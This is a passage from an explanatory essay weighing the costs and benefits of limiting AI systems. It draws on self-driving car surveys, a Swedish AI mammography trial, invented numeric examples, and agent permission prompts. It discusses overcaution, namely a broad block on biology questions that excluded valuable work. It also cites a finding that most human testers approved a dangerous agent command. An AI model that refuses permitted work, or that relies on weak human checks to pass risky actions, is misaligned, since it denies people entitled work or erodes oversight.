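This is some of the clearest evidence that people can trust a less capable system more, and the crash figures suggest that their trust is partly misplaced. But Level 2 leaves the driver in charge, so people who trust it may be trusting themselves. People also have good reason to worry more about a malfunction when nobody is there to take over. And they had to judge Level 5 cars without any to observe.

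Comfort with automation also depends on the setting. Over the same period, drivers became more comfortable with full automation on trains and underground railways, where fixed rails make movement more predictable, but less comfortable with it in taxis, buses and private cars.

In a February 2026 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that only 5 per cent of American adults had ridden in a driverless car. Pew's *Most U.S. adults say they would be uncomfortable* reports that 71 per cent would be uncomfortable riding in one and 7 per cent would be very or extremely comfortable. Britons were the most wary of the eight nationalities in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73 per cent uneasy about driverless cars.

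This caution could lead to more injuries, because people go on driving themselves when AI is kept from doing it. If Waymo's figures are right, every million miles that people drive on these streets instead of riding in its cars leads to about three more injury crashes.

### AI in breast screening

A Swedish trial suggests that AI should be used in breast screening, even though missed cancers can be fatal. About 106,000 women had either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or screening supported by AI. The AI scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores.

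Gommers and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that screening found 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without it. The remaining cancers were found between screenings. False alarms were no more common with AI. The medical news site ecancer (2026) reports that interim results had also shown a 44 per cent cut in radiologists' reading workload.

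The two groups did not have the same number of known cancers, so it isn't quite right to say that withholding the AI would mean missing about 7 more cancers in every 100. For every 100 cancers in the standard group, screening found 74 and the other 26 were found afterwards. Cancers found between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, so there were about 23. If these were 19.5 per cent of the AI group's total, screening must have found about 95.

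For every 100 cancers in the standard group, screening without the AI found about 21 fewer. Only about 3 of these seem to have been diagnosed before the next screening, and that difference was not statistically significant. Most of the others would presumably have been found at a later screening, when some might have been harder to treat. Some might never have caused harm, and finding those exposes women to unnecessary treatment. The trial has not yet shown how many lives earlier detection saves, but withholding the AI would delay many diagnoses and give radiologists much more to read.

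The trial shows why high stakes alone don't justify limiting an AI. The alternative was two radiologists who missed about a quarter of the cancers, so patients would still have been exposed to error without the AI. The trial doesn't support unrestricted use of general-purpose AI in medicine, because the system it tested did one job and radiologists still made the decisions.

### When a limit is worth its cost

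A limit is most likely to be worthwhile when an uncaught error would do severe or permanent damage. If people can still undo a mistake when they discover it a week later, they may lose little more than the effort of fixing it. An agent that edits a document can keep the old version, but nobody can recall a sent email or restore a deleted file that had no copy.

Users also have to check the remaining tasks well. In the invented example, they must catch at least 61 per cent of the limited assistant's errors, or more errors will get through than with the capable assistant, even though the limited one does less work.

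The value of the excluded tasks can easily determine which assistant is better. If each of the 40 were worth 0.1, the limited assistant would be better whenever the harm from an uncaught error exceeded about 4. If each were worth 5, the break-even point would be about 192, but at that level even the limited assistant would do more harm than good, so it would never be the best choice.

For a limit on capability to improve safety, there must also be few substitutes for the limited model. Removing hacking knowledge from one open model achieves little if an attacker can download another company's model that is better at hacking. A limit on a hospital's own software is harder to get around, although a doctor in a hurry may still paste a patient's notes into a public chatbot.

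Requiring an agent to ask before it sends an email does well on these tests, since the user can check an irreversible step in a few seconds and the work still gets done. Anthropic's original block on almost all biology questions to Claude Fable 5 is harder to justify because it excluded a great deal of valuable work, although it guarded against a catastrophe.

### When the limited system is the worst choice

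Partial automation suggests that a limited system can be a worse choice than both a simpler system and a more capable one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a driver mishandles 10 of every 10,000 dangerous moments, and automatic braking prevents half of the resulting crashes, leaving 5. A partly automated car mishandles 20 of the same moments, and its bored driver catches half of those errors. Automatic braking prevents half of the remaining 10 crashes, which also leaves 5, so the extra automation does not make driving safer. A fully automated car that mishandles only 3 is safer than either, even if nobody catches its errors.

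The simpler system works because the driver keeps driving and it steps in only when something goes wrong, while the most capable one doesn't need the driver at all. The system in between relies on people to stay attentive but takes over the driving that keeps them attentive. It may still be worth having for comfort on a long journey, but that is a separate benefit from safety.

Similarly, a coding agent that asks permission for every command relies on its user to notice a dangerous one, but most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command. A tool that suggests code for a programmer to run might be safer, because the programmer stays involved in the work. A more capable agent that works alone on a copy of the project might also be safer, because a bad command can't damage the original.
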